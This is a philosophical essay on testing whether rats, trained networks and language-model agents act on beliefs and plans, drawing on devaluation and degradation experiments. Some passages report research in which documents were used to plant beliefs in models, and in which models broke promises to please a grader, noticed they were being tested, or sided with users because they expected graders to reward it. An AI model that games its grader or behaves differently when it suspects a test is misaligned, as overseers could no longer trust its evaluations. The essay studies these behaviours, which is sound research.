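Højmark and colleagues tested their copies without any further reward training, so this failure doesn't directly undermine their results. A grader's preference for a style of quotation marks also conflicts with few of a model's existing beliefs. The honesty documents may have conflicted with more of them, especially the documents in which OpenAI's leadership puts finishing the task above honesty.

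The copies may also have been only acting as if they believed the documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that finding out whether document training has worked is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes, and that role-play is a danger in both cases. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the documents' claims were planted. They found one, but the search could detect only suspicions that the model stated.

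A model can also learn a fact without using it. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues' models answered direct questions correctly but often did not use the facts when writing code. The researchers therefore dropped two parts of the usual method that make the new facts less prominent: a marker at the start of each document and a share of ordinary web text. Højmark and Scheurer describe further adjustments in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a guide for people running the method.

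### The requirements these results bear on

The promise-breaking experiment is most relevant to the first of the five requirements, that an agent's actions change when its beliefs about the facts change. The late checkpoint meets this requirement for one belief, about what earns the grader's approval.

The second requirement, that the action changes no matter how the agent acquired the belief, looks more doubtful. Højmark and colleagues also stated the two authorities' preferences in the prompt. Measured this way, the gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank. Models often ignored the statement unless a further instruction told them to consider it. Sometimes they recognised that they were being tested, and one model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. These results don't clearly show that the requirement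 fails, because it covers only beliefs the agent actually has, and a model that suspects a trick may not believe what it reads.

The third requirement is that the agent uses the same belief in other plans, and here the cake experiment is more informative than the promises experiment. The model used the same false temperature in code for an oven and in a budget for a bakery, which serve different purposes. The o3 checkpoints used their beliefs about the grader in many tasks, but perhaps always for the same purpose, to please it.

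There is a little evidence on the fourth, that the agent has plans for situations it hasn't yet met. The three models trained to please an authority were asked whom they served before they read any documents, and they named the right authority in 82% to 99% of their answers. When they later learned what that authority wanted, they mostly acted on it. This resembles announcing a plan and then carrying it out, but the announcement was very general and the researchers had trained the preference into the models.

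None of these experiments tested the fifth requirement, that the agent can negate and disjoin its plans and reason with them. The method could be adapted to test one part of it, inference from a plan back to the facts. An experimenter could take a model that reliably follows the grader but doesn't know which quotation marks the grader prefers, and get it to accept that single quotation marks are the thing to use in a certain task. If the model reasons from its plan as the woman in the windowless room does, it should conclude that the grader prefers single quotation marks.

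## What passing the tests shows

Heyes and Dickinson argued in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) that a rat acts on a belief and a desire if it gives up an action both when the outcome loses its value and when the action stops making the outcome more likely. If they are right, an artificial agent that passes both tests may also act on a belief and a desire. That would not settle whether the agent has plans in Gibbard's sense, because those plans combine with beliefs in a different way.

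### The argument from belief and desire

In outline, Heyes and Dickinson's argument has three premises.

1. An action merits explanation by belief and desire only if it results from a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome, and the two interact rationally.
2. An action that depends on such a belief will change when the agent learns that the action no longer causes the outcome.
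3. An action that depends on such a desire will change when the agent no longer wants the outcome.

Contingency degradation tests for the belief, and outcome devaluation tests for the desire. If the agent registers either change but keeps performing the action, we shouldn't explain the action by belief and desire.

An action can pass one test and fail the other. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes how rats approach the place where food usually arrives. They approach less once the food has lost its value, but they keep approaching even when the experimenter withholds the food whenever they do. So their approach doesn't seem to depend on a belief that it will get them food, which a devaluation test alone would not reveal.

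The three premises don't show that an agent that passes both tests has a belief and a desire unless we also assume that nothing simpler would pass. The successor learner makes this assumption doubtful, because it can pass both tests yet keep pressing the wrong button after learning that the two rooms have swapped contents. Whether its stored prediction counts as a belief depends on how widely an agent must be able to use its beliefs.

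### Allen and Bekoff's objections

In 1995 Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a hypothesis about beliefs in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing for a devalued food, one can always say that it still wants the food or hasn't noticed the change. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and recommend their tests as useful in practice, not as logical proof. But they think researchers can be too cautious. People are tempted to see beliefs and desires even in sunflowers that turn to the light, so someone has to specify when such explanations are unacceptable.

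Allen and Bekoff's point also applies when an agent passes a test. Akam and colleagues built agents that looked like planners on the two-step task but were following elaborate habits, and a sceptic could invent such a habit to explain almost any pass. That explanation becomes less plausible as the agent passes more varied tests, because the habit has to become more elaborate each time.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution can make a mindless response look rational in those surroundings, so the only way to find out whether an animal is acting rationally is to test it where its actions have different effects. The same reasoning applies to trained networks, with training in place of evolution. For example, the CoinRun agent seemed to want the coin until the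 researchers moved it.

Their third objection was that a mental state, such as a predator's "search image" of its prey or a bee's "cognitive map", could be about something without leading to rational action. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state was about something for the animal itself, unless the state could guide behaviour that made sense given what it was about.

Researchers can also examine the internal activity of artificial networks. But Bush and colleagues' evidence of plans in their Sokoban agent was persuasive because, when they changed the activity that seemed to represent its route, the agent took the new route. So even this evidence meets the standard that Heyes and Dickinson set.

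*Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) argues against defining mental content before doing the experiments. Early chemists sorted metals by properties such as density and colour, but they would have been wrong to define gold by these properties before anyone understood atoms. On this approach, passing both tests is a good reason to group an agent with animals that have beliefs and desires, though later work might change the grouping. Heyes and Dickinson can accept this, since they never claimed that a single experiment could settle the matter.

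### Agents that look ahead

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial agents that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets a lower standard for being an agent at all. The system must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that takes account of how its outputs affect later inputs and promotes reward over a whole episode. Q-learning qualifies because it passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it. An image classifier doesn't, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. So a learner that acts on stored values can fail a devaluation test and still be an agent.

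Passing a devaluation test isn't enough to show that an agent searches ahead, since the successor learner passes without any search. Swapping what the rooms contain, or looking inside the network, would give better evidence.

Butlin also thinks an agent's history matters. Suppose an engineer records what a reinforcement learner does in every situation, then trains a second network to copy it. The two behave identically, but Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training took no account of the effects of its outputs. If he is right, behavioural tests alone cannot show that a network is an agent, since the copy would pass every test the original passed. The experimenter would also have to know how the network's developers trained it.

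For the same reason, Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. During that training, a model's outputs don't affect what it reads next. Many current models have also had other training. Schulz and Scheuber describe reward training in which a model acts over many steps in a software environment and is rewarded based on how the whole episode turns out. Such training seems to meet Butlin's condition.

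*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agents by their ability to model what would happen if they acted in various ways, which would exclude learners that rely on stored values. By contrast, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that people act intentionally both when they think things through and when they respond quickly and automatically, so it would be odd to say that only agents that look ahead can have intentions.

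"Acting for a reason" can also have a more demanding meaning, which is acting because we see a reason to. Suppose we see the last bus about to leave and start running, with no view about whether we hope to reach it in time or hope the driver will see us and wait. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* argues that such running is reasonable and serves a purpose, but is different in kind from an action we do because we see a reason for it. Butterfill thinks that rats respond to reasons without being aware of them. On this view, passing a devaluation test can't show that an agent is aware of its reasons, because rats pass these tests too.

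### Reasons tied to one context

Hurley argues that animals can have reasons for action in one kind of situation that don't carry over to others. She calls these "islands of practical rationality". For example, a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C might work out that A dominates C. The same monkey might be unable to reason this way about which of three trees has the most fruit.

Hurley sets two conditions for an animal to act on reasons of its own. First, it must be able to pursue the same goal in different ways and use the same action for different goals. Second, it must be able to make mistakes. A thermostat meets the first condition in a simple way, because it does whatever brings the room to the temperature on its dial. But nothing about a thermostat determines whether it is failing to reach one target or succeeding at reaching another. Hurley thinks that more complex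 control, together with the functions that evolution gives an animal, can make mistakes possible, though she admits that she has no conclusive argument for this.

The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty. Its training history does not settle whether running past the coin was a mistake, because the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level fit that history equally well.

Hurley illustrates her islands with Sheba, a chimpanzee that Sarah Boysen studied. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimp got the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the other. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, so she kept getting fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already understood, and Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing to the fuller dish. Perhaps she couldn't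 stop herself pointing at food, or the numerals made it possible for her to act on the rule at all. Hurley prefers the second explanation. Three of the chimps in a later experiment did just as well when one dish held sweets and the other a numeral, although the sweets should still have been tempting.

Sheba acted on the rule with numerals but not with sweets, so a tester who used only one of them would have misjudged her ability. A tester could misjudge a language model in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned a sequence far better when the story was about acrobatics than when it was about potions.

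People's reasoning also depends on context. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Most people don't realise they need to turn over D and 7 to check the rule. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Hurley says people still have a general ability to reason, and that their use of language is evidence of it. Fluent language is weaker evidence for a language model, because its training text probably includes Wason's puzzle and the answer.

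### Beliefs that serve many purposes

Some philosophers think a state must be more widely usable than this to count as a belief. Stephen Stich held that beliefs are *inferentially promiscuous*, meaning that they can combine with almost any other belief to yield new conclusions. Gareth Evans's *generality constraint* requires that thinkers be able to recombine the parts of their thoughts, so someone who can think that the lever is broken and that the flap is open must also be able to think that the flap is broken. Evans compared a person who believes that a food is poisonous with a rat that avoids the food after being ill. The rat only avoids the food, but the person might also warn a friend about it or serve it to an enemy.

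Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, give an example of a message whose parts can't recombine. A waiter writes "142" for Sichuan beef with rice and "147" for beef in oyster sauce with noodles. The chef knows what to cook, but nothing in either number stands for beef, so he can't read off how much beef the order needs. A rat could pass both tests with a similarly unstructured representation of the fact that pressing brings pellets. A pass therefore doesn't show that the rat meets Evans's constraint.

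Still, rats can do more than Evans's comparison suggests. In the Cambridge experiment, the rats' aversion affected both what they ate and their lever pressing. Shea and colleagues describe a 1929 experiment by Blodgett in which rats explored a maze with no food in it. After they first found food there, they went straight to it on the next run, whereas rats new to the maze needed several runs. The first group had learned the layout when it served no goal, and later used that knowledge to reach the food.

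The language model that learned a false baking temperature used it in quite different tasks, which is much closer to what Stich and Evans had in mind. But a language model's beliefs don't always affect what it does. Some of Højmark and colleagues' early models could state what the grader preferred but ignored it when they wrote code.

I would not require an agent that acts for reasons to be able to use each belief in every plan it bears on (full promiscuity), because people would often fail too. But Gibbard needs a broader ability to plan, because he wants to explain moral judgments, which people make about situations far from their own. An agent whose only plans were about levers could hardly make such judgments. The third of the five requirements, which says only that the same belief must serve some other plans, is a reasonable minimum.

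### From an outcome's value to a plan

An agent that passes the tests has combined the value it places on an outcome with a belief about what an action causes. The rat, for example, wants pellets and believes that pressing the lever brings them. In Gibbard's account, a plan for a situation combines with a belief about which situation one is in, as when the woman with the umbrella plans to take it in rain and believes that it is raining.

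The rat looks more like the woman if we describe it as planning to press whichever lever brings pellets. Its belief about the lever is then a belief about which situation it is in, and degradation changes that belief. Devaluation is harder to describe this way. A rat that comes to find pellets disgusting may just have stopped wanting them, which is closer to giving up a plan than to learning a fact. So degradation more directly tests the first requirement, that actions change with factual beliefs, although devaluation is usually the cleaner experiment.

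The trouble with this redescription is that it works for anything that passes. On Yalcin's account, an agent that has no plan for a situation acts on its beliefs and desires alone, and such an agent would pass both tests. A pass therefore gives little reason to think that the agent has a plan as well as a desire. (Some plans, such as keeping a promise whatever comes of it, would even make an agent fail.)

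*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. It argues against Michael Bratman's view that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to pursue and starts deliberation about how, because a model-based learner works out both at once. On the paper's definition, an agent that passes the tests by searching ahead is planning. But the definition describes a way of reaching a decision, whereas a plan in Gibbard's sense is a state that settles what to do. An agent that searched afresh at every step and kept none of the results could pass any number of devaluation tests without settling anything in advance.

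Some psychologists include beliefs about the situation in their definitions of goal-directed control. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* says that a goal-directed agent must know what its actions cause "given the current state or context". But the standard tests keep the animal in the same box with the same lever throughout, so they don't show what it would do if it came to believe it was somewhere else.

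### What makes a trigger a belief and a rule a plan

A stimulus-response rule has the form of a plan. "When you read 'amber', reply K" assigns an action to a situation, just as "If it rains, take an umbrella" does. Having this form is not enough to make something a plan, because every habit would then be one.

For the trigger to be a belief, the agent has to respond to what it takes the situation to be, not just to the cue. An experimenter can test this. Suppose "amber" means that a triangle is available, and the agent learns that today's display is faulty and always shows "amber". If a belief triggers K, the agent should stop relying on the word. It should also reply K if the display is blank instead but it has other evidence that a triangle is available.

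The second check needs care because associations can spread. If a tone has often come just before "amber", the tone alone may start to trigger K. Evidence that has never accompanied "amber" is better, because the agent then has to infer that a triangle is available.

For the rule to be a plan, the agent should be able to adopt it without practice and drop it without retraining. The agent should also be able to fail to follow it. If an agent plans to reply K but replies P, it has made a mistake by its own standard, whereas an agent with only a rule might have acquired a different rule. Correcting the reply before getting any penalty or other feedback would be one sign of a plan. An agent could do all this and still, as Pettit warns, combine its plans and beliefs blindly.

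### Scoring the evidence

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), a language-model agent answered each trial with one of six codes, including codes for choosing an option, vetoing, deferring and recalling an earlier commitment. The experimenters fixed the right answer in advance and hid it from the model. Across seven datasets, the full agent responded to reasons better than a version without the reasons, responded to vetoes better than a version without the vetoes, and did better on memory than a version that answered more randomly. This is evidence that the agent's choices depend on reasons and earlier commitments, but it doesn't show that the agent would carry out a commitment, because the agent only had to give the code for recalling it.

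The table scores the evidence so far against the five requirements.

| Requirement | Rats | Trained networks | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions change with factual beliefs | Good, for beliefs about what pressing earns | Fair: networks respond to changed inputs, but stored responses might explain it | Good, for one model's beliefs about what its grader rewards |
| 2. It doesn't matter how the agent acquired the belief | Doubtful: a new dislike of food can affect approach at once but lever pressing only after the rat tastes the food again | Untested | Doubtful: beliefs from training documents changed actions more reliably than statements in the prompt |
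| 3. The same belief serves other plans | Some: rats used what they had learned about an empty maze to reach food | Indirect: agents that achieve many goals must encode how their actions work | Good in written tasks, less clear in action |
| 4. The agent has plans for situations it hasn't met | None | Some: the Sokoban agent forms routes in advance, but within a familiar game | Weak: models named the authority they would serve before learning what it wanted |
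| 5. The agent can negate and disjoin plans and reason with them | None | None | None that concerns the agent's own plans |

Each column combines results from different agents. For example, the model that learned the false baking temperature isn't the one that broke its promises. So the table doesn't show that any single agent meets even the first three requirements. A "None" in the table mostly means that nobody has looked.

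The Sokoban result shows how to find signs of a plan in an agent that can't talk. Something similar may be possible with rats. Shea and colleagues describe recordings by Johnson and Redish of cells that track a rat's position. Before the rat chose between two routes, the cells for positions along one route became active, followed by those for the other. This is preliminary evidence that rats consider routes in advance, though in a maze they already knew.

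### Testing a plan for a situation not yet met

To meet the fourth requirement, an agent must have a plan before the situation it covers arises. Suppose a language-model agent trades in a market where each day is calm, windy or foggy, and it has never traded on a foggy day. In fog it can send the command J, which earns half a point for certain, or M, which earns one point half the time. Both commands earn the same on average, so wanting as many points as possible doesn't determine which one the agent will choose.

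1. *Give two copies different plans.* Train one copy to answer "J" when someone asks what to do in fog, and train the other to answer "M". Neither copy trades in fog during this training.

2. *Make the agent infer that it is foggy.* Both copies know that boats stay in harbour on windy days and that the lighthouse is dark on calm days. The day's report says that the boats are out and the lighthouse is lit, but it never mentions fog. Neither sign should have appeared alongside fog in the training.

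3. *Let each copy trade without feedback.* The measure is the gap between the copies, meaning how much more often the first sends J on foggy days than the second.

4. *Repeat the test on windy days, with the same two commands available.* The gap should now be close to zero. If it is just as large, the training has simply made one command more likely in general.

A large gap that appears only in fog would show that the agent acts on an answer it learned to give about an imagined situation when it infers that it is in that situation. If there is no gap, the copies may have learned only what to say, or they may have failed to infer the fog. Asking duplicates of them about the weather would show which.

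In an easier version, the agent decides for itself what to do in fog, and its decision stays in its context. But the kind of forecast that Schulz and Scheuber propose would probably be that the agent passes, since most text stays consistent with what came before it. The experimenter should at least compare the agent with a copy that reads the same decision attributed to another trader. If the copy follows the decision just as often, the agent may be following the text rather than its own plan.

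### Testing inference from a verdict back to a fact

The fifth requirement includes the kind of inference that the woman in the windowless room makes. Suppose one copy of the trading agent plans to send J in fog and K on all other days. It gets no weather report, but an adviser who has seen the weather tells it which command to send. What it should conclude about the weather depends on its plan.

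| The agent's plan | It accepts that J is the thing to send | It accepts that K is the thing to send |
|---|---|---|
| J in fog, K otherwise | It is foggy | It isn't foggy |
| K in fog, J otherwise | It isn't foggy | It is foggy |
| J in all weather | Nothing about the weather | It has to change its plan |

The experimenter tests what the agent has concluded by giving it a separate task that depends on the weather, such as deciding whether to book a ferry that doesn't sail in fog. The task mentions neither the commands nor the advice. Comparing the first two rows is the main control, because agents with opposite plans should draw opposite conclusions from the same words. An agent that plans to send J in all weather can consistently reject the advice to send K, but it shouldn't treat the advice as evidence about fog. None of the agents should conclude anything about the weather if the adviser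 hasn't seen it either.

An agent with a perfect score might still be reasoning from a belief about a rule rather than from a plan. For example, a clerk who knows her company's rule for foggy days could make the same inferences from what a colleague tells her about the rule, without intending to follow it. The experimenter should therefore run both tests on the same copies, since the first test shows whether the plan governs what the agent does.

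## What failing the tests shows

An agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome may be acting from habit. But an agent with plans can also fail a devaluation or degradation test. Its plan may have nothing to do with the outcome, or it may be acting on an earlier decision that it hasn't reconsidered. It may also do something it didn't intend, or believe that the outcome has lost its value only in another setting.

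### Plans that don't depend on the outcome

Suppose a woman has promised to feed her neighbour's cat every morning, and the neighbour pays her £5 a day. The neighbour then runs out of money and stops paying, but the woman keeps feeding the cat because she promised. She would fail a devaluation test if the experimenter took the money to be the outcome. She would also fail a degradation test, because she would still feed the cat if the neighbour paid her either way.

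Her plan does depend on some facts. If the neighbour comes home early and tells her she no longer needs to come, she stops, whereas someone who went purely from habit might turn up the next morning anyway. The first of the five requirements covers only facts the plan depends on, so an experimenter has to find out what change would release the agent from its plan, and make that change.

Some psychologists think that model-free learning explains much of this rule-like behaviour. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) and *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) apply the idea to moral dilemmas. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Cushman argues that pushing people has usually ended badly, with distress or a reprimand, so we have come to assign a low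 value to pushing itself, whereas flipping a switch has no such history. If this is right, someone who refuses to push the man resembles a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants, because a stored value controls the choice in both cases.

There is some evidence for this. Cushman and colleagues asked people to smack a doll against a table or point a fake gun at someone. People showed physical signs of stress although they knew nobody would be hurt, and they reacted more strongly when they did these things than when they watched. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* offers a further hint. It reports that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help others also tended to rely more on model-free learning when avoiding harm to others, though the correlation was 0.37 in only 36 people.

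Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raises three objections. The first is that finding an action unpleasant is different from thinking it wrong. She imagines Sam, who is in his favourite coffee shop when an armed robber comes in. Sam may never want to go to a coffee shop again, but he won't think it's wrong for others to go. Ayars suggests that a moral judgment also requires recognising that the action breaks a rule.

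Ayars's second objection is that, if Cushman is right, people with different experiences of violence should judge the footbridge case differently, and there is little sign that they do. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so men might be expected to condemn the push more than women. A study of 8,778 people found that men condemned such harm slightly less. Ayars admits that other differences between men and women could hide the effect.

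Finally, people think it worse to bomb civilians deliberately than to kill them as a foreseen side effect of bombing an enemy. The civilians die either way, so it is hard to see how people would have learned the distinction from past consequences. They might have learned it because intended harm is punished more, but Ayars replies that we rarely excuse foreseen harm in everyday life. A child who knowingly breaks things while reaching for something behind them still gets told off.

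More recent evidence partly answers the second objection but doesn't support the model-free account. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each choice before making the next. In the first experiment, the share who broke the rule for the greater good rose from 52% to 68% over 13 choices when doing so always turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule always turned out well.

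Experiencing consequences can change how much people rely on moral rules, although it affected their choices more than their judgments. But models that learned the probabilities of good and bad outcomes fitted most participants' choices better than models that stored values did. The experience also had no detectable effect on how people felt about pretend harm. Someone may therefore follow a rule because following rules has generally worked out well, even while ignoring the outcome in a particular case. She would fail a test that devalued one outcome, yet she might give up the rule if it kept leading to bad results.

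### Plans that resist reconsideration

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an artificial agent around Bratman's view that intentions end deliberation. Once the agent has decided to buy a book, it only has to work out how to get to the shop and how to pay. It ignores options that conflict with the plan, so it doesn't keep comparing the trip with everything else it could do. This saves time, which matters because the world can change while the agent thinks.

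The design also includes an override that makes the agent reconsider its plan under certain conditions. Sometimes a better option conflicts with the plan but doesn't trigger the override, so the agent carries on even though a little thought would have changed its mind. In a devaluation test, such an agent might know that the food is worthless and be able to work out that it should stop seeking it, but never consider doing so.

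Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains why even a good design will sometimes have this result. The check that triggers reconsideration has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. But such a limited check can't always predict what deliberation would conclude. Suppose that reconsidering lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points, and that on one trial in fifty it would gain the agent a full point. Reconsidering on every trial would lose 0.1 points per trial to gain 0.02 on average, so the agent does better to stick to its plan most of the time. If a devaluation affects hundreds of trials, though, the losses from sticking to the plan add up, and an agent that never reconsiders has a poor override.

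The rival view in *Plans, Planning, and Intention* is that planning means simulating outcomes with a model, so no separate intention has to come first. Someone deciding whether to get a drink can simulate reaching for it as part of the same decision, grouping the small arm movements into larger actions.

The two views differ on what a failed test shows. Suppose the experimenter has checked that the agent knows the food is worthless and knows what pressing leads to. On the simulation view, the agent wasn't planning when it pressed, because a simulation using the food's current value would have favoured stopping. On Bratman's view, the agent may have been carrying out a plan it made earlier.

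The simulation view leaves open when the agent should rerun the simulation. An agent with limited time can't do so constantly, so its earlier decisions will have some of the stability that Bratman describes. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992) argues that such stability can arise simply because reasoning takes time and an agent has to schedule it. Bratman's view also fits better with Gibbard's view that a plan can last after the thinking has stopped.

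An experimenter can look for a settled plan by changing the available means. For example, the language-model agent replies K to "amber" to earn triangles, which are now worthless. The experimenter disables K and tells the agent about a new command that also earns triangles. If the agent uses the new command, it is still pursuing triangles, because a habit of replying K wouldn't lead it to do so. This result doesn't show why it pursues them, so the experimenter also has to check that it has learned they are worthless.

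### Slips and weakness of will

Someone who reaches for the light switch during a power cut is probably acting out of habit. She hasn't given up any plan, and she will stop when she notices.

Some behavior that looks habitual in an experiment is not a habit. Ironside (2023), in *An Investigation of the Prerequisites to Goal-Directed Control*, studied a test that researchers often use with people who have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Participants learn which of two keys to press for each of six fruits, and each correct press earns another fruit. The researchers then announce that two of the earned fruits are worthless. The original fruits appear again in quick succession, and participants have to press only when the fruit they would earn is still valuable.

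Researchers usually subtract the rate of pressing for worthless outcomes from the rate for valuable ones, and treat a low score as a sign of habit. But someone who presses on 95% of both kinds of trial gets the same score, zero, as someone who is confused and presses on 10% of both, and only the first looks habitual. In a preliminary experiment with 135 people, Ironside found that those who didn't fully know which fruit led to which outcome were much less sensitive to devaluation. People who were worse at choosing the action that had earned a given outcome were also less sensitive to it, with a correlation of 0.48.

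In the main study, 114 people with symptoms of the disorder had to press a third key to refuse a worthless outcome, so that a deliberate refusal could be distinguished from a failure to respond. Ironside concluded that the disorder had more to do with trouble carrying out goal-directed actions than with habit. Poor knowledge of what the actions led to also explained much of what would otherwise have looked like habit.

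Slips leave a plan in place. A harder case for Gibbard is a smoker who sincerely thinks she ought to give up today but has no plan to do so. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, point out that Gibbard's account seems to rule this out, because it equates judging an act right with planning to do it. Gibbard finds it incoherent to say that an act is best but that one doesn't favour it. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that even if this is so, someone can coherently think an act right and not plan to do it, as in ordinary weakness of will.

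One possible reply draws on *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Kurth, 2014), which takes planning in Gibbard's sense to mean endorsing an act, or seeing it as worth choosing. The smoker endorses giving up, so in this sense she has a plan. But the looser the connection between endorsing an act and doing it, the less a failed test can count against having a plan. If an agent kept collecting worthless triangles, its defenders could still claim that it planned to stop.

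The agent's word is therefore not enough to show that it plans to stop using K. An experimenter could let the agent disable K before the test, much as a smoker might throw away her cigarettes. If the agent chose to do so, that would be some evidence that it plans to stop, especially if it left other commands alone. The experimenter could also check whether the agent takes back a K before it gets any feedback, or makes fewer mistakes when it has more room to reason.

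### Thinking that the change applies somewhere else

Even an agent that predicts the consequences of every action can fail a devaluation test. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent that had no habits or stored action values but had to infer which circumstances it was in, since the same action might lead to different results in different circumstances. When food made the agent ill, it could infer either that the food was now bad everywhere it had met it, or that it was in new circumstances where the food was bad. In the second case, it had no reason to stop pressing a lever for the food once the old circumstances returned.

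In a simplified example, an agent has had N training trials, each with a lever present and a pleasant pellet. It then finds a pellet with no lever in sight, eats it and falls ill. It gives the old circumstances a starting weight of N, the number of times it has met them, and gives new circumstances a small fixed weight of 0.1. It then multiplies each weight by the chances, under those circumstances, of finding no lever and of falling ill. It has never seen either in the old circumstances, so it estimates each chance there as 1/(N + 2). It has no data on new circumstances, so it estimates each chance there as 1/2.

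Weight of old circumstances = N × 1/(N + 2) × 1/(N + 2)

Weight of new circumstances = 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025

| Training trials | Weight of old circumstances | Weight of new circumstances | Probability that the circumstances are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 46% |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 62% |

More training makes the old circumstances more familiar, but it also makes the missing lever and the illness more surprising. With these numbers the second effect is larger, so the agent trained for longer is more likely to conclude that it is somewhere new.

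Whether the agent attributes bad pellets to the old circumstances or to new ones affects whether it keeps pressing. In Garrett and colleagues' simulations, a good pellet is worth 1 and illness is worth −3. Suppose the agent eats 15 bad pellets after 30 good ones. If it attributes them all to the old circumstances, it estimates the chance of a good pellet there at 31/47 and of illness at 16/47. A pellet's expected value is then (31 − 48)/47, or about −0.36, so pressing has no point. If it attributes the bad pellets to new circumstances, its estimates for the old ones stay at 31/32 and 1/32. A pellet's expected value in the old circumstances is still (31 − 3)/32, or about 0.88, so it makes sense to keep pressing there.

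In the full simulations, agents with 30 training trials pressed less after the food had made them ill. Agents with 60 trials pressed about as much as control agents whose illness was not linked to the food. Both the 30-trial and 60-trial agents avoided the pellets when offered them without the lever, because that situation resembled the one in which they had fallen ill. This is a problem for experimenters, because an agent can pass the usual check that the food has lost its value and still expect good food from the lever.

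Something similar happens in real rats. Bouton and colleagues made rats averse to a food in a different place from where they had learned to press for it. Back in the original place, the rats ate less of the food, but they pressed no less than rats without the aversion.

Garrett and colleagues don't claim that their model accounts for all behavior that looks habitual. It doesn't easily explain why an animal keeps pressing a lever after eating its fill, because the animal is still full when the lever returns and has little reason to think that the food has lost its value only elsewhere. It also doesn't easily explain persistence after contingency degradation, because an agent that inferred new circumstances would start with no expectation that pressing brought food.

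The same problem could arise for a language model that learns in a separate phase of training that triangles are worthless. It might conclude that they are worthless only in tasks like the one in that phase. If it then keeps replying K to "amber", its action fits its beliefs, so failing the test isn't evidence that it fails the first requirement.

### Do model-free agents already have intentions?

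Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent can intend an outcome without being able to predict it. They start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent's reward gives it something like a want, and that training gives it something like a belief by making successful actions more likely. They admit that the second comparison may stretch the idea of belief too far.

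They also discuss another test of Duff's, on which an agent intends an effect if it would regard the action as a failure without that effect. For agents that store values, Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for something like disappointment. The obvious candidate is the reward prediction error. In the two-button agent, button A has a stored value of 0.8 and usually brings food. If no food comes, the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The error is also −0.8 if food comes after it has become worthless. If the button unexpectedly brings sugar worth 1, the error is +0.2, the same as for food worth 1.

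By this test, the agent was never trying to get food. At most it was trying to get reward, and any other source of reward would have served equally well. If the experimenter has also switched off learning, the agent may compute no error at all, in which case no outcome counts as a failure by the agent's own standard.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free agent may have intentions only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. A devaluation test doesn't change the agent's training history, so failing the test is no evidence against this kind of intention. But an intention like this isn't a plan in Gibbard's sense, because it doesn't combine with what the agent learns after training.

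The comparison with people's automatic actions doesn't close this gap. An experienced driver changing gear formed a relevant intention at some point and can still drop it when her beliefs change, whereas a simple model-free agent has no such intention.

### A checklist

The checks below are for the agent that keeps replying K to "amber" after triangles have lost their value. More than one explanation may apply, so all the checks are worth running on copies of the agent.

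1. *Ask what K earns and what triangles are worth.* If the agent doesn't know, its failure may be due to ignorance.

2. *Devalue the triangles in the setting used for the test.* Check their value with "amber" on display as well. If the agent now stops, it probably thought that the earlier change applied somewhere else.

3. *Look for a rule that doesn't depend on triangles.* If the agent has promised someone to reply K, have that person release it. If it stops, it was following a plan that the devaluation didn't affect.

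4. *Disable K and offer another way to get triangles.* If the agent takes it, it is still pursuing triangles. Then make carrying on more costly and see whether it reconsiders.

5. *Look at its replies when the outcome is still valuable.* Frequent mistakes there suggest general trouble with the task.

6. *Let the agent disable K beforehand or correct its reply before any feedback.* If it does either, it probably plans to stop, even if habit causes the slips.

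7. *Test whether "amber" itself triggers K.* A habit should produce K after "amber" more than after other cues, even when the agent knows that K earns nothing it wants. Without this evidence, habit is only the explanation left over after the other checks.
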